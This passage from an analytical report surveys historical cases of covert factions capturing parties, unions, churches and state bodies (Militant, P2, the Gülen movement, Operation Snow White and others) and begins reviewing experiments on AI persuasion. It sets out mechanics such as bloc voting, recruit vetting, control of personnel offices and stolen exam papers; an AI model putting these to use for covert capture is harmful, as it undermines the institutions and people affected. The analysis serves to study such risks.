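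Its leaders then began holding mass meetings for every Labour member in the city, usually announced by word of mouth. The leaders reported orally, so opponents had no text to amend, and the crowd often shouted down anyone who tried. These meetings gave the councillors binding instructions and in effect chose the council's leader and committee chairs. Some meetings drew 500 people. By the bloc arithmetic, about 45 disciplined votes could control a meeting of that size if everyone else were indifferent, and Ferguson estimates that Militant had about 600 members on Merseyside. Unions that were not affiliated to Labour could not send delegates, although they represented over a third of the council's workforce. Derek Hatton, a prominent Militant and the council's deputy leader, chaired the committee that controlled new appointments.

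Militant's control of meetings did not enable it to make the city's teachers and clerks accept their own dismissal. In June 1985 the Labour group voted for a budget that would run out of money before the year ended, hoping to force Margaret Thatcher's government to pay more. In September its leaders discovered that the law obliged them to issue redundancy notices to all 31,000 employees. They issued the notices and promised everyone their jobs back after victory, but most of the unions refused to cooperate.

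### Why Labour took eleven years

Labour's officials had long known about Militant. In 1964 Reg Underhill, later the party's national agent, revealed that six of the 11 members of the Young Socialists' national committee were under Trotskyist influence. In November 1975 he gave the executive a report that quoted a 45-page internal Militant document. In it, Militant boasted of being the only organised left opposition at regional conferences, hoped for half a dozen MPs, and described many local parties as shells.

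A committee of the executive recommended that the report "lie on the table", which meant that nobody would publish it or follow it up. The minister Barbara Castle wrote in her diary that an attempt to send the recommendation back failed by 16 votes to 12. Executive members outside the committee had no official access to the report they were voting on, though Castle had seen a leaked copy.

| Date | Supporters Militant claimed | What Labour's executive did |
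|---|---|---|
| Late 1975 | 775 | Left Underhill's report on the table |
| 1977 | Over 1,000 | Withheld his documents and recommended political education |
| 1980 | 2,000 | Took no action on further documents |
| 1982 | 3,500 | Backed a register of groups and ruled Militant ineligible |
| 1983 | 5,844 | Expelled the five members of the editorial board |
| 1986 | 8,000 | Expelled leaders of the Liverpool party |

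These are Militant's own numbers, which Ferguson and MacGregor collected. MacGregor, who belonged to a rival group, distrusted them and pointed out that Militant's newspaper had only 10,000 paid sales a week in the summer of 1984. Gregory's minutes give 2,056 members for November 1981, somewhat below the 2,300 in MacGregor's list for that year, but they roughly match her later figures. In 2018 Taaffe still put the peak at 8,000. Even if the true peak was half that, Militant grew about fivefold after Underhill exposed it, so the case doesn't fit the model of leaks in which one disclosure ends a conspiracy.

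Labour hesitated to act against Militant mostly because of the memory of earlier purges. In the 1950s the party's right had disciplined left-wingers who had nothing to do with Trotskyism, and in 1973 Labour had abolished its list of proscribed organisations. Many people on the left disliked Militant but expected to be the next target. The executive's inquiry in 1977 accepted that Militant held secret meetings but still advised against disciplinary action. The left's fear had some basis, since *Labour's U-Turns* (1983), a hostile briefing by the Conservative Party's research department, quotes a leading right-winger on the executive who wanted to "deal with" other left groups too.

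Underhill retired in 1979 and posted his evidence to every constituency party and union at his own expense. He wrote to the executive again in December 1980 and got a four-line reply. As late as November 1981, Labour's leader, Michael Foot, was telling the executive that he opposed expulsions. He changed his mind within weeks, probably after a group of MPs from several wings of the party warned him that the party would split. His call for an inquiry then passed in committee by 10 votes to 9.

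The inquiry found that Militant was a centrally controlled caucus, not just a newspaper. It proposed a register of acceptable groups, partly to avoid bringing back the old list. The 1982 conference approved the register by 5,173,000 votes to 1,565,000, but only because the big unions cast their block votes for it. The constituency parties were overwhelmingly against it.

Militant's cover as a newspaper then caused serious problems for the executive, because nobody could say who was a member. Lawyers warned the executive that it might lose in court. Other bodies, such as Labour Friends of Israel, had also failed to qualify for the register, so punishing Militant alone would look arbitrary. In February 1983 the executive expelled only the five people on the editorial board, whose names were in print.

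Local parties and unions responded to Militant differently. An article from the period in New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2026) describes a Sheffield constituency that held Militant supporters unfit for party office, while delegates of the transport workers voted down a similar ban. In Blackburn, expelling six people took nearly two years, even with Gregory's minutes, and the national executive upheld the decision by only 14 votes to 12. Militant's members in Lancashire had predicted that expulsion would be "a blessing" for their organisers, who could stop attending Labour meetings. The number of supporters Militant claimed fell by 9 per cent in 1984 and then rose to a new high. MacGregor attributes most of its growth in those years to a wider surge on Labour's left, which neither expulsion nor delay had caused.

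The policy could not change until the balance on the executive changed. *The Fightback of the Traditional Right in the Labour Party* (Hayter, 2004) describes how a few trade-union leaders, the St Ermins Group, set out in 1981 to win back the executive by coordinating their unions' votes. Neither Foot nor most of the party knew about the group. Hayter belonged to it and writes with sympathy, but by her own account a concealed bloc was essential to the defeat of Militant. The group was not building a separate party and broke no membership rule, but its method was otherwise hard to distinguish from a faction's.

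The rest of the votes came as a result of events in Liverpool. After the redundancy notices, the executive suspended the District Party and sent in investigators, who heard about intimidation and broken rules. According to Massey, this evidence persuaded five left-wing members of the executive to side with Foot's successor, Neil Kinnock, increasing his majority from 15-14 to 20-9. The newspaper report *Kinnock wins battle to try leftists* describes police escorting him through a jeering crowd of 600 on the day the executive charged 16 people. Seven left-wingers later walked out of a hearing, leaving 14 members, one short of the quorum, and the executive had to change the quorum to continue. Hayter puts the final number of expulsions at eight, and Ferguson puts it at twelve.

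Ferguson believes Labour could have dealt with Militant in 1975, before it grew. That may be true, but Labour's early action against Militant's main rival had mostly helped Militant. The better argument for acting early is that Militant could do little without Labour. In July 1991 a candidate it backed against Labour in a Liverpool by-election got 6.5 per cent of the vote, compared with Labour's 53. Labour expelled the two remaining Militant MPs that year, and both lost as independents in 1992, although one, Dave Nellist, came within four points of the Labour candidate. The organisation split, left Labour and became a small party of its own.

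### Communist leaders in American unions

The CIO, a federation of industrial unions, formed in the United States in the 1930s. Its founder, the miners' leader John L. Lewis, needed experienced organisers and knowingly hired Communists. They worked hard, and many won office in the unions they had helped to build. Party members often agreed on policy before union meetings. Many officers never said publicly that they belonged to the party, because doing so could cost them their jobs. By the late 1940s, Communists and their allies led about a dozen unions with roughly a million members in total, although the party never had 100,000 members.

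The foreign policy positions of the Communist-led CIO unions revealed their ties to the party. Several changed their view of the war in Europe when Moscow did, in 1939 and again in 1941. After the war they opposed the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Western Europe, and in 1948 many backed Henry Wallace's third-party presidential campaign against the candidate the CIO supported. The CIO expelled two unions in 1949 and nine more in 1950, after internal trials in which prosecutors compared the unions' resolutions with the changing party line. It also set up a rival to the largest of them, the electrical workers' union, and the rival took much of its membership. A law that made union officers swear they were not Communists had already weakened the old leaders.

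*Left Out* (Stepan-Norris and Zeitlin, 2003) examined how these unions had treated their members, comparing their constitutions and whether opponents of the leadership could organise and compete for office. The Communist-led unions were, on the whole, more democratic than their rivals. This was partly because Communists did best in unions that workers had built from below, which tended to be democratic whoever led them. A democratic constitution also doesn't stop an officer from hiding his loyalties. Still, members who could have voted these leaders out kept them in, often because the leaders won good contracts, so "capture" is a doubtful word for some of these unions, even where leaders did hide their loyalties. The CIO lost perhaps a fifth of its members and some of its most democratic affiliates through the expulsions.

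### Santamaria's Movement

Communists led several of Australia's most important unions by the end of the Second World War. B. A. Santamaria, a Catholic activist in Melbourne, set out to beat them with their own methods. In 1941 he founded the Catholic Social Studies Movement, which its members called "the Movement". It had small local groups, a chain of command and a newspaper, and its members kept quiet about its existence. The Catholic bishops gave it money. It also had a great advantage in vetting recruits. Parish priests already knew many of the men it wanted and could judge who was devout, active in a union and able to keep quiet, while a Communist recruiter might need months to learn as much about a stranger.

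The Movement worked largely through the Industrial Groups, which operated openly. The Labor Party had set them up to run anti-communist candidates in union elections, and they included people who had no connection with the Church. One of the Movement's allies, Laurie Short, was not a Catholic and had once been on the far left. He won the leadership of the ironworkers' union when a court overturned the 1949 election, in which his Communist opponent had claimed victory. Union members knew about the Industrial Groups and could vote accordingly, but few knew that many of the Groups' most active people took guidance from an organisation outside the party.

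In 1952 Santamaria wrote to the archbishop of Melbourne, Daniel Mannix, that the Movement could transform the leadership of the whole labour movement within five or six years. In October 1954, four months after losing a general election, Labor's federal leader, H. V. Evatt, publicly denounced the Movement. Evatt had courted Santamaria before that election, so principle was probably not his only motive. The party dissolved its executive in Victoria, where the Movement was strong, and shut the Movement's delegates out of the 1955 national conference.

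Seven federal MPs left to form an anti-communist Labor party, and all seven lost their seats at the next election. Like Militant's candidates, they had depended on the host party's name. But Labor suffered far longer. The breakaway party, later the Democratic Labor Party, urged its voters to give their second preferences to the conservatives, and Labor did not regain federal office until 1972. The bishops' money and the parish network had given the Movement reliable recruits at little cost. Because of these church ties, the Movement's exposure also divided Labor along religious lines, which made the damage much harder to repair.

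### Progressive Labor and the American students

The constitution of Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the best-known American student movement of the 1960s, originally excluded Communists. Delegates removed this rule in 1965 because they saw it as a leftover from the anti-communist purges of the previous decade. Early the next year Progressive Labor, a small Maoist party founded by former members of the American Communist Party, closed its own student organisation and told its members to join SDS.

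Members of Progressive Labor argued the party's line quite openly within Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) and gathered sympathisers in a caucus, the Worker Student Alliance. Their discipline gave them an advantage because SDS disliked permanent leaders and parliamentary procedure. People who arrived with an agreed position, stayed until the end and voted together had far more influence than their numbers would suggest. By 1969 SDS had over 300 campus chapters and about 30,000 supporters, and Progressive Labor was a serious contender for its leadership.

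The national officers responded with a faction of their own, the Revolutionary Youth Movement. At the convention in Chicago that June, they led a walkout, declared Progressive Labor expelled and claimed the organisation, so two bodies now used the name SDS. The officers' side soon broke up, and one part of it, the Weathermen, turned to bombings and closed the national office. Progressive Labor's version lasted until 1974, but it had few of the students who had made the SDS name valuable.

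The old clause might have slowed Progressive Labor down, though Labour's bans had only driven Communists to conceal themselves. SDS was also strained by the Vietnam War and by its leaders' growing impatience with peaceful protest. Its more specific weakness was the lack of an accepted way to settle fights between organised groups. The officers could see the bloc clearly, but the only response they found was to split the organisation in two.

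### The Southern Baptists and the use of secrecy

Conservatives took over the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, mostly in the open. Paul Pressler, a Texas judge, and Paige Patterson, who ran a Bible college in Dallas, believed that the denomination's seminaries no longer taught that the Bible was free of error. They had worked out from the bylaws that the denomination's president could indirectly influence who ran the seminaries. Delegates from the churches meet once a year and elect the president, who cannot give orders to any congregation but appoints a committee. That committee nominates a second committee, which nominates the trustees of the seminaries, mission boards and publishing house. The delegates normally approve these names, and the trustees then hire and dismiss the people in charge.

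Only some of the trustees' terms end each year, so the plan required about ten years of friendly presidents. The conservatives' candidate, Adrian Rogers, won in 1979 with 51 per cent of the vote, and their candidates kept winning. In 1980 Pressler said publicly that the trustees were the key. The moderates understood this and organised against him. In 1985 about 45,000 delegates came to the meeting in Dallas, nearly three times as many as in 1979, but the conservative president still won with 55 per cent. By the early 1990s conservatives controlled the boards and were replacing the heads of seminaries. Many moderates gave up and formed their own fellowship in 1991.

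The conservatives won control of a denomination of more than 13 million members in little over a decade, and their opponents knew the plan for most of that time. Militant took 19 years from the launch of its paper to get control of one city's council, and lost it within three years. Churches and parties differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a faction gains more from broad support than from secrecy. Pressler's side could explain its programme from pulpits and bring in delegates by the busload, whereas a secret faction would have to reveal its plan to everyone it brought in that way.

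Secrecy is more useful to a group that the rules exclude or that would lose an open vote on its aims if the other members turned up. As Labour's executive found, partial secrecy also lets people who would rather not act keep saying that nothing has been proved.

This affects who would gain most from AI. A popular faction can already find a hundred volunteers, so software would only save it some time. An unpopular faction, with perhaps five people it trusts, would gain far more, but it would still lack the votes unless software could also win over real members or pass off fake ones as real. Either kind of faction could use the chain of appointments in the Baptist bylaws equally well, and a few allies in the right committee posts can be worth more than a large following.

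### What the cases cannot count

Histories like these show how capture works and the years, staff and trusted people it requires, but not how often it succeeds. Campbell and McIlroy mention at least seven revolutionary organisations that entered the Labour Party between the 1930s and the 1980s, and only Militant took over the party in a major city. A success rate can't be calculated from this list, because some of the other groups wanted only a few recruits and got them, and the list includes only groups that somebody noticed.

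The witnesses were also the factions' opponents or rivals, since people tend to write about a faction after beating it or losing to it. Hayter helped to defeat Militant, Ferguson had negotiated with Liverpool's council leaders as a trade unionist, and MacGregor wrote for a competitor.

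## Case histories of secret networks inside states

Conservatives in the Southern Baptist Convention had to win a vote every year to control appointments. In an army or a tax office, senior officers decide whom to promote, a personnel department decides who goes where, and examiners decide who gets in, all without a vote. Anyone who controls those few decisions can fill the institution with allies, while most of its staff notice only that some careers go better than others.

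Secret networks targeted posts of this kind in Syria, South Africa, Italy, Turkey and the United States. None of the five is a pure case of covert capture. The Syrians used tanks to complete their takeover, the South Africans served a party that won elections, and the American network mostly wanted to steal files.

### Five officers and the army's personnel office

In 1958 Syria merged with Egypt under the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. He insisted that Syria's parties disband, and the leaders of the Ba'ath, a socialist and Arab nationalist party, agreed. Five Syrian officers stationed in Egypt did not accept the decision and set up a secret Military Committee without telling the party's founder, Michel Aflaq. Some accounts date the committee to 1958, others to closer to 1960.

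The three members who later mattered most were Muhammad Umran, Salah Jadid and Hafez al-Assad, all from Syria's Alawite minority. The committee looked for recruits among party comrades, fellow officers from the provinces and sometimes relatives. This made vetting easy, since somebody on the committee had usually known the man or his family for years. The committee stayed tiny, with perhaps fifteen members by 1963 in an army of tens of thousands.

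On 8 March 1963, after Syria left the union, the committee seized power with other groups of officers. Ziad al-Hariri, an independent who had led the coup, became chief of staff. Jadid took the duller job of running the bureau that handled officers' transfers and promotions. Over the next few months the new rulers dismissed several hundred officers (historians often give 700), and the bureau filled many of the gaps with reservists and other men the committee trusted. In June, while Hariri was visiting Algeria, the committee moved his supporters out of their commands. He lost his own post in July. Ten days later officers loyal to Nasser attempted a coup with a few hundred men and failed, which gave the committee a reason to purge more of Nasser's supporters. By November Jadid was chief of staff.

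Coups don't count as covert capture, and the committee would have failed without troops. But the coup brought several groups of officers to power at once, and the personnel bureau did much to determine which of them kept it. A general with a tank brigade is dangerous only while his battalion commanders obey him, and Jadid could replace them.

In 1964 Umran, a member of the committee, fell out with Jadid and Assad and told Aflaq what the committee was and what it was planning. His colleagues sent him to Spain as ambassador. The party's civilian leaders now knew about the committee, but by then they had too few soldiers on their side to act against it. In February 1966 Jadid's faction overthrew them in fighting that killed about 400 people. Assad removed Jadid in 1970, and the Assad family ruled Syria until 2024.

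### The Broederbond's slow admissions

The Afrikaner Broederbond ("brotherhood") began in 1918 as a society for young Afrikaners who resented the dominance of English speakers in South African business and government. It became secret within a few years. Only white, Afrikaans-speaking Protestant men could belong, and they could not apply to join.

A Broederbond member proposed a candidate without the man's knowledge. The local cell discussed his church, his marriage, his politics and the language he spoke at home. If he passed, the national executive circulated his name to the other cells across the country, so that any member who knew something against him could object. A member sounded him out only after that. The process took at least several months, and his proposers had already known him for years. From 1958 the Broederbond also had a youth wing, the Ruiterwag, in which older members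 could watch likely candidates for much longer. New members swore never to reveal the organisation's business or membership, even if they left.

The Broederbond had about 2,700 members in 1944 and about 12,000 by the late 1970s, in some 800 cells that met in private homes. Many were teachers and clergymen. Headmasters and school inspectors in the Broederbond could help one another get promoted, and they also helped educate the next generation of candidates. When the National Party won the 1948 election and introduced apartheid, members moved into the highest offices. Every head of government from then until 1994 belonged to the Broederbond. Piet Meyer chaired both the Broederbond and the state broadcaster for over a decade.

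It is hard to say how much of this was capture. White voters knew what the National Party stood for and kept electing it, and a prime minister who wanted Afrikaner nationalists in senior posts could appoint them without a secret society's help. Ambitious men also had good reason to join the Broederbond once it was powerful, so its long list of important members partly reflects whom it admitted rather than whom it promoted. Its secret influence probably mattered most at lower levels, for instance when a school board had to choose between two equally qualified candidates and several board members had sworn the same oath as one of them.

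Public exposure did not stop the Broederbond. Prime Minister J. B. M. Hertzog denounced it in a speech in 1935. In 1944 another prime minister, Jan Smuts, cited a military intelligence investigation when he ordered public servants to leave the group or resign, but the National Party lifted that ban after it took office. In 1963 Beyers Naudé, a clergyman whose father had helped found the group, was losing his faith in apartheid. He showed some of the Broederbond's papers to a theologian, Albert Geyser, who passed them to a Johannesburg newspaper. In 1978 two journalists, Ivor Wilkins and Hans Strydom, published a book that named about 7,500 members.

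At the FBI-laboratory leak rate in Grimes's model, a secret group of 2,700 people would have about an even chance of exposure each year, but the Broederbond had a serious exposure only about once every ten or fifteen years. It survived each one because, after 1948, the people with the power to act on the leaks were its own members. It gave up its secrecy only as apartheid was ending, when it became an open association called the Afrikanerbond.

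### The list in Licio Gelli's suitcase

Italian Freemasonry had a custom that suited a secret faction. New members normally joined a local lodge, whose members voted on them, but in the country's largest Masonic body, the Grand Orient, the Grand Master could also initiate a man alone. These "covered" brothers were kept off the ordinary registers and placed in a lodge called Propaganda Number Two, or P2. Licio Gelli, a businessman from Arezzo in Tuscany, gradually took over this lodge. Anselmi (1984), in *Relazione della Commissione parlamentare d'inchiesta sulla loggia massonica P2*, the majority report of a parliamentary inquiry, found that successive Grand Masters gave him blank membership cards to fill in as he liked. In 1974 the masters of the Grand Orient's other lodges voted to abolish P2 because they thought it too compromising. It continued in greater secrecy, with about sixty names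 on its official roll and far more on its real one.

Gelli never called all of P2's members together. He divided them into 17 groups, with a central one for himself, and told newcomers to bring any need directly to him. If a stranger approached them in his name without warning, they were to send the person away and report it. The lodge's written rules allowed the head of a public body to learn the names of at most about 5 per cent of the members who worked under him. With Gelli at the centre, P2 was close to a star-shaped network, which suits a group when outsiders often notice contacts between its members.

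The inquiry found no sign of long vetting. P2 drew on several Masonic bodies, whose members had already shown that they could keep quiet, and a general's rank was public. In a letter to one of his group leaders, Gelli claimed more than forty initiations a month in 1979. He may have exaggerated, since that would be half of the known membership in a single year, but the claim hardly suggests careful checks. Some officers later told disciplinary hearings that their superiors had invited them to join and hinted that it was a necessary step in a career, according to a text of the inquiry's findings printed in l'Unità (1984).

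Members stayed in line mostly out of self-interest. Under the rules, one of the lodge's main tasks was to help "friends" gain more authority, because each member's power added to the power of the whole. Anselmi concluded that every member understood this aim and that it was the main reason for joining. Members understood the lodge's larger aim of secretly steering Italian politics to different degrees, depending on their position. The inquiry found no evidence that they ever acknowledged it openly. Gelli was also well placed to blackmail people, since he held papers on many of them.

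### How the police found the list and what it proved

The discovery in March 1981 came out of an investigation by two Milan magistrates into Michele Sindona, a Sicilian financier who had gone to prison in the United States for fraud. Time's *Italy*, a 1981 news report, describes evidence that lodge members had helped him jump bail in New York by faking his kidnapping. A witness close to Sindona pointed the magistrates to Gelli, and on 17 March they sent the Finance Guard, Italy's financial police, to search Gelli's premises at Castiglion Fibocchi, near Arezzo.

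During the search, the commander of the Finance Guard, General Orazio Giannini, telephoned the colonel in charge to warn him that "all the top people" were on the list and that the operation could badly damage the force. The colonel carried on and reported the call. Giannini's own name was among the 962. The most revealing papers were in a suitcase. If the search team had taken only what was in the safe, they would have had a list of distinguished Freemasons and little about what they did. The prime minister, Arnaldo Forlani, published the names in May, and his government fell within days.

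Many of those named said that the list was false, so the inquiry tested it in several ways:

- Experts read the ribbon still in the typewriter of Gelli's secretary. It showed that she had finished the list before 8 March, including 18 men whom Gelli planned to initiate on the 26th.
- For 276 names, a receipt matched an entry in the lodge's accounts and a deposit in Gelli's bank account on the same day or the next.
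- For 262 names, the inquiry had a signature on an application, an oath or a cheque.
- Older membership lists contained 310 of the names.
- Of 671 people whom magistrates questioned, only 235 denied belonging, and the inquiry had documents that contradicted 116 of them.

These groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. A few names may still be wrong, and the list may also be incomplete, since Gelli told a magazine in 1976 that the lodge had 2,400 members. Rome's chief prosecutor did not believe that the list was genuine. Some members of the inquiry also dissented, among them Bastianini (1984), in *Relazione di minoranza*, who voted against the majority report, and Ghinami (1984), in *Relazione di minoranza*, who objected to its method. But a forger would also have had to fake four years of matching bank deposits, so the majority's view is much more likely.

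The list included 195 military and police officers, 92 of them generals or colonels. It also included the heads of both secret services created by a 1978 reform, and the head of the body that coordinated them. A Carabinieri officer who had served in Milan described a power group there that operated outside the chain of command, and every man he named as part of it was a P2 member. When an outsider took over the division, two more P2 officers soon arrived in the city, and the army's police staff put a successful anti-terrorist unit under their command.

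It is less clear that Gelli got these men their jobs. One general testified that Gelli always knew about senior appointments well in advance. Gelli boasted of having arranged several, and admitted taking an interest in the choice of one secret service chief. Wiretaps recorded him and his friends confidently discussing who should next command the Carabinieri before the serving commander's term ended, but his apparent favourite did not get the post. The number of generals on his list doesn't show that he could get men promoted, because he may have recruited them after they became generals. Anselmi even argued that the secret services had controlled Gelli, not the other way round, while conceding that this could not be conclusively proved. The evidence does establish that hundreds of officials had a private loyalty their institutions didn't know about, and that some of them used it in decisions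 about postings.

### Schools and examination papers in Turkey

The movement around the Turkish preacher Fethullah Gülen was far larger than the other four networks, and most of it was not secret. It began in İzmir around 1970 and grew into a worldwide chain of schools, newspapers, businesses and charities. Estimates of its following range from several hundred thousand to a couple of million or more. The great majority taught, studied or gave money, and probably knew nothing of any plan for the state. Critics accused an inner part of the movement of placing people in the police, the courts and the army and directing them from outside.

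The schools and student hostels were an ideal source of recruits. Former members describe older students, or "big brothers", who lived with younger ones, helped them with homework and prayed with them. After several years, a mentor knew which boys were clever, devout and discreet. By these accounts, the promising ones got encouragement and coaching for police colleges, military schools or law faculties, and kept a mentor once they were in. Few adults have the trait that recruiters for such a network look for, but by starting with schoolchildren, the movement could help to create it.

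Most Turkish public jobs require competitive examinations, which are meant to prevent favouritism but do so only if the questions stay secret. In 2010 about 350 candidates correctly answered all 120 questions in one part of the national civil service examination, and several of them were married to each other. The authorities annulled that part and held it again. Prosecutors later charged followers of Gülen with stealing the questions, and have made similar accusations about entrance tests for the police and the foreign ministry.

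A hypothetical example shows how much a stolen exam paper can help a faction. Suppose that 1,000 people compete for 50 posts, and 40 of the candidates belong to the faction. About two of the 40 will get in if they are no better than the rest, but nearly all will if they have the answers. In a force of 10,000 that replaces 500 people a year, a faction that takes 200 of those places each year would make up a fifth of the force after ten years, provided its members stayed. It would gain this share without anyone voting for it, and its members' files would all show excellent exam results.

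The Justice and Development Party, which came to power in 2002, also helped the movement. It saw Gülen's followers as educated allies against a hostile secular establishment and knowingly promoted many of them. Between 2007 and 2013, police and prosecutors whom many observers linked to the movement brought mass trials of secular officers on charges of plotting coups. Some of the main evidence turned out to be forged. One set of documents, supposedly from 2003, contained traces of software that did not exist until years later. Higher courts eventually threw out the convictions, but by then other officers had been promoted into the commands the accused had lost. After a constitutional change in 2010, a slate that included judges sympathetic to Gülen won seats on the national council that decided judges' postings and promotions.

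The network came to light in stages. In 2010 Hanefi Avcı, a police chief who had once been close to the movement and had sent his children to one of its schools, published a bestselling book about its hold on the police. Police arrested him soon afterwards for allegedly helping a far-left group, a charge that few people who knew his politics believed. The movement and the government broke publicly in December 2013, when prosecutors opened corruption cases against people close to the government and the government called the cases an attempted coup by Gülen's followers. In July 2016 part of the army attempted a coup, and about 250 people died resisting it. The government blamed Gülen and dismissed well over 100,000 public employees.

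Gülen, who lived in the United States from 1999 until his death in 2024, denied all of this. He condemned the coup attempt and said any sympathiser who had joined it had betrayed his ideals. His supporters argued that graduates of good schools naturally did well in examinations and had as much right to public jobs as anyone else. In 1999, television stations broadcast sermons in which he seemed to tell followers to advance quietly through the state until the time was right. He said someone had doctored the recordings. In 2006, a Turkish court acquitted him of trying to overthrow the secular order.

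Turkey's highest courts have since ruled that the movement was an armed terrorist organisation and that it directed the coup attempt. These rulings deserve caution, because they came after the government had removed thousands of judges, and much of the testimony came from suspects with strong reasons to cooperate. In 2019 the Ankara Bar Association reported that police had tortured former diplomats in custody while questioning them about the foreign ministry examinations. Most scholars still accept that Gülen's followers were heavily overrepresented in the police and judiciary, that some coordinated their work there in secret, and that some officers who took part in the coup attempt belonged to the movement. They disagree about whether Gülen ordered it. A committee of the British House of Commons concluded in 2017 that some followers had probably taken part but that public evidence against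 the organisation as a whole was thin.

### A typist in the tax office

In the 1970s the Church of Scientology ran a campaign, Operation Snow White, to deal with unfavourable government files about itself and its founder, L. Ron Hubbard. Its Guardian's Office, which handled intelligence and legal threats, had its headquarters in England, a national office in Los Angeles and local branches in about thirty American cities. At their trial in 1979, nine members, including Hubbard's wife, Mary Sue, accepted a detailed account of the evidence, which a blog republished as the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulation of Evidence* (2023). Few other networks have left such a detailed record of how they placed an agent.

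Michael Meisner, who ran the operation in Washington, had been a Scientologist for two and a half years when the Guardian's Office recruited him in 1973. He then trained for about four months, mostly in Los Angeles, in subjects that included running agents and filing memoranda correctly. In the late summer of 1974, officials in Los Angeles told him to find a loyal Scientologist who could get a job at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Meisner and a colleague interviewed church members for weeks without finding anyone suitable. The officials then chose Gerald Wolfe, who moved to Washington in October and started work at the IRS as a clerk-typist on 18 November, despite a hiring freeze.

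At least ten officials knew about this plan to place one typist. Each step went up the chain of command for approval, which came back by telex, and a superior in England sent his congratulations. Wolfe's pass let him and Meisner into the building after hours, where they copied files on Scientology and made themselves false identity cards on the agency's equipment. A second recruit, Sharon Thomas, became personal secretary to the Justice Department lawyer handling one of the church's lawsuits. Neither she nor Wolfe could make official decisions, so this was espionage rather than capture. The closest the church came to influencing appointments was a plan to gather personal information on a government lawyer, Nathan Dodell, and use it to get him removed from his post.

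According to *United States of America, v. Henning Heldt and Duke Snider* (1981), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the defendants' appeal, Wolfe and Meisner reached Dodell's office through a law library in the Washington courthouse. The night librarian noticed two men using the prosecutors' photocopier on 21 May 1976 and again a week later, and raised the alarm, which eventually ended the operation. When the men returned on 11 June, two FBI agents asked for identification, but their IRS cards looked genuine and the agents let them go. Three days later the FBI found out that Wolfe's card was false. On 30 June one of the agents happened to meet him in a corridor of the IRS building, where he had worked for 19 months, and arrested him.

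Both men had cover stories ready. Wolfe said he had met a stranger in a bar who was teaching him legal research, and they had made the cards while drunk. Prosecutors offered him a minor charge if he would tell the truth. To their puzzlement, he pleaded guilty to a serious one instead, then repeated the story to a grand jury. The same discipline failed with Meisner. The church hid him in California for months, and when he grew tired of waiting and threatened to act on his own, its staff put him under guard and once moved him between buildings handcuffed and gagged. In June 1977 he escaped and surrendered to the authorities. His account led to searches by more than 200 FBI agents and other officials, who found the orders, telexes and coded transcripts neatly filed.

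Grimes's model of leaks assumes that outsiders never discover anything by themselves, but here an outsider, the librarian, made the key discovery without knowing what the men were after. Church officials on two continents had relied on meticulous paperwork to run agents in Washington, and prosecutors used it as proof against people who had never entered a government building.

### How many knew, and how long vetting took

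| Network | People who knew the plan | Time spent knowing a recruit first | How members got posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Committee | 5, later perhaps 15 | Years of shared service or family ties | Control of army transfers and promotions |
| Broederbond | All members knew of mutual help, the executive knew the rest | Years, plus months of formal checks | Recommendations, school boards, later the government |
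| P2 | Hundreds knew of mutual help, Gelli and a few others knew the rest | Apparently little | Contacts among senior officials |
| Gülen movement | Unknown, but a small part of the following | Several years from school age | Coaching, stolen examination papers, allies in government |
| Snow White | At least 10 officials for the first agent | Often years in the church, then weeks of interviews | Ordinary job applications |

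The figures are rough, but the numbers in the first column are very small wherever a count is possible. To control a vote among 10,000 indifferent voters, a faction needs about 200 people who will all turn up. The Syrian committee took over an army several times that size with about fifteen members, because one bureau decided where every officer served. The voting formulas don't account for such a powerful post, because they count every member equally.

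Training and examinations work more slowly because they affect only new recruits, but those recruits appear to have earned their places. A purge speeds up the takeover. The Syrian dismissals and the Turkish trials opened senior posts within months that retirement would have taken years to open, and in both countries the faction had people waiting to fill them.

Vetting was slow in almost every case, but the networks rarely had to do most of it themselves. Families, barracks, schools and congregations had already tested people in the course of ordinary life. Meisner's fruitless interviews show how hard it is for a faction to find someone who is both trustworthy and employable in one particular office. P2 was the exception. It vetted people quickly, and its members, who had joined for their careers, did less to protect it. About two-thirds of those whom magistrates questioned did not deny belonging.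 Wolfe, by contrast, had joined for his faith, and he lied to a grand jury for his church.

AI could greatly reduce the work of search and paperwork, which took the Guardian's Office a great many staff hours. It is harder to see how software would replace five years in a school hostel. The more direct risk is in appointments. If a ministry uses an AI system to rank candidates for promotion or mark its entrance examinations, whoever secretly controls that system has much the same power as Jadid had in his personnel bureau, and needs even fewer people to use it.

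## Experiments on AI as recruiter, interviewer and organiser

No ethics board would let researchers use AI to recruit people into a secret faction inside a real church or ministry, so the experimental evidence comes from lawful work that resembles a faction's, such as changing voters' minds, raising money, interviewing job applicants and settling disagreements. AI did much of this work as well as people or better. But a secret faction needs people who will keep quiet for ten years, not just stay in a job until next month, and there is hardly any experimental evidence on that.

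### Persuasion in a single conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that argued for it. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, opinion moved 9.4 points further than in a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive mix of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

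The models were most persuasive when they supplied many factual claims. Models told to give information and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. But many of the claims were wrong. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under the information instruction, compared with 78 per cent under the others. These errors may not matter in a single chat with a stranger, but a union member who hears false claims about the pension fund can check them with the treasurer.

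Tailoring the argument to the individual added less to its persuasiveness than many people had feared. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several methods, some of which gave the model the person's age, politics and stated reasons for their opinion. The methods added an average of 0.43 points, and none added more than one.

A smaller experiment had seemed to show a larger benefit. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, paired 900 people with a human or GPT-4 for a ten-minute debate, and gave some opponents a short profile of the person they were debating, with details such as age, education and politics. GPT-4 with a profile had 81 per cent higher odds of winning people over than a human without one. The article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with a profile than without. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues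 withdrew that claim because they had miscalculated the p-value, which was 0.07, not 0.04. With only 900 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, but the much larger British study suggests that any difference is small.

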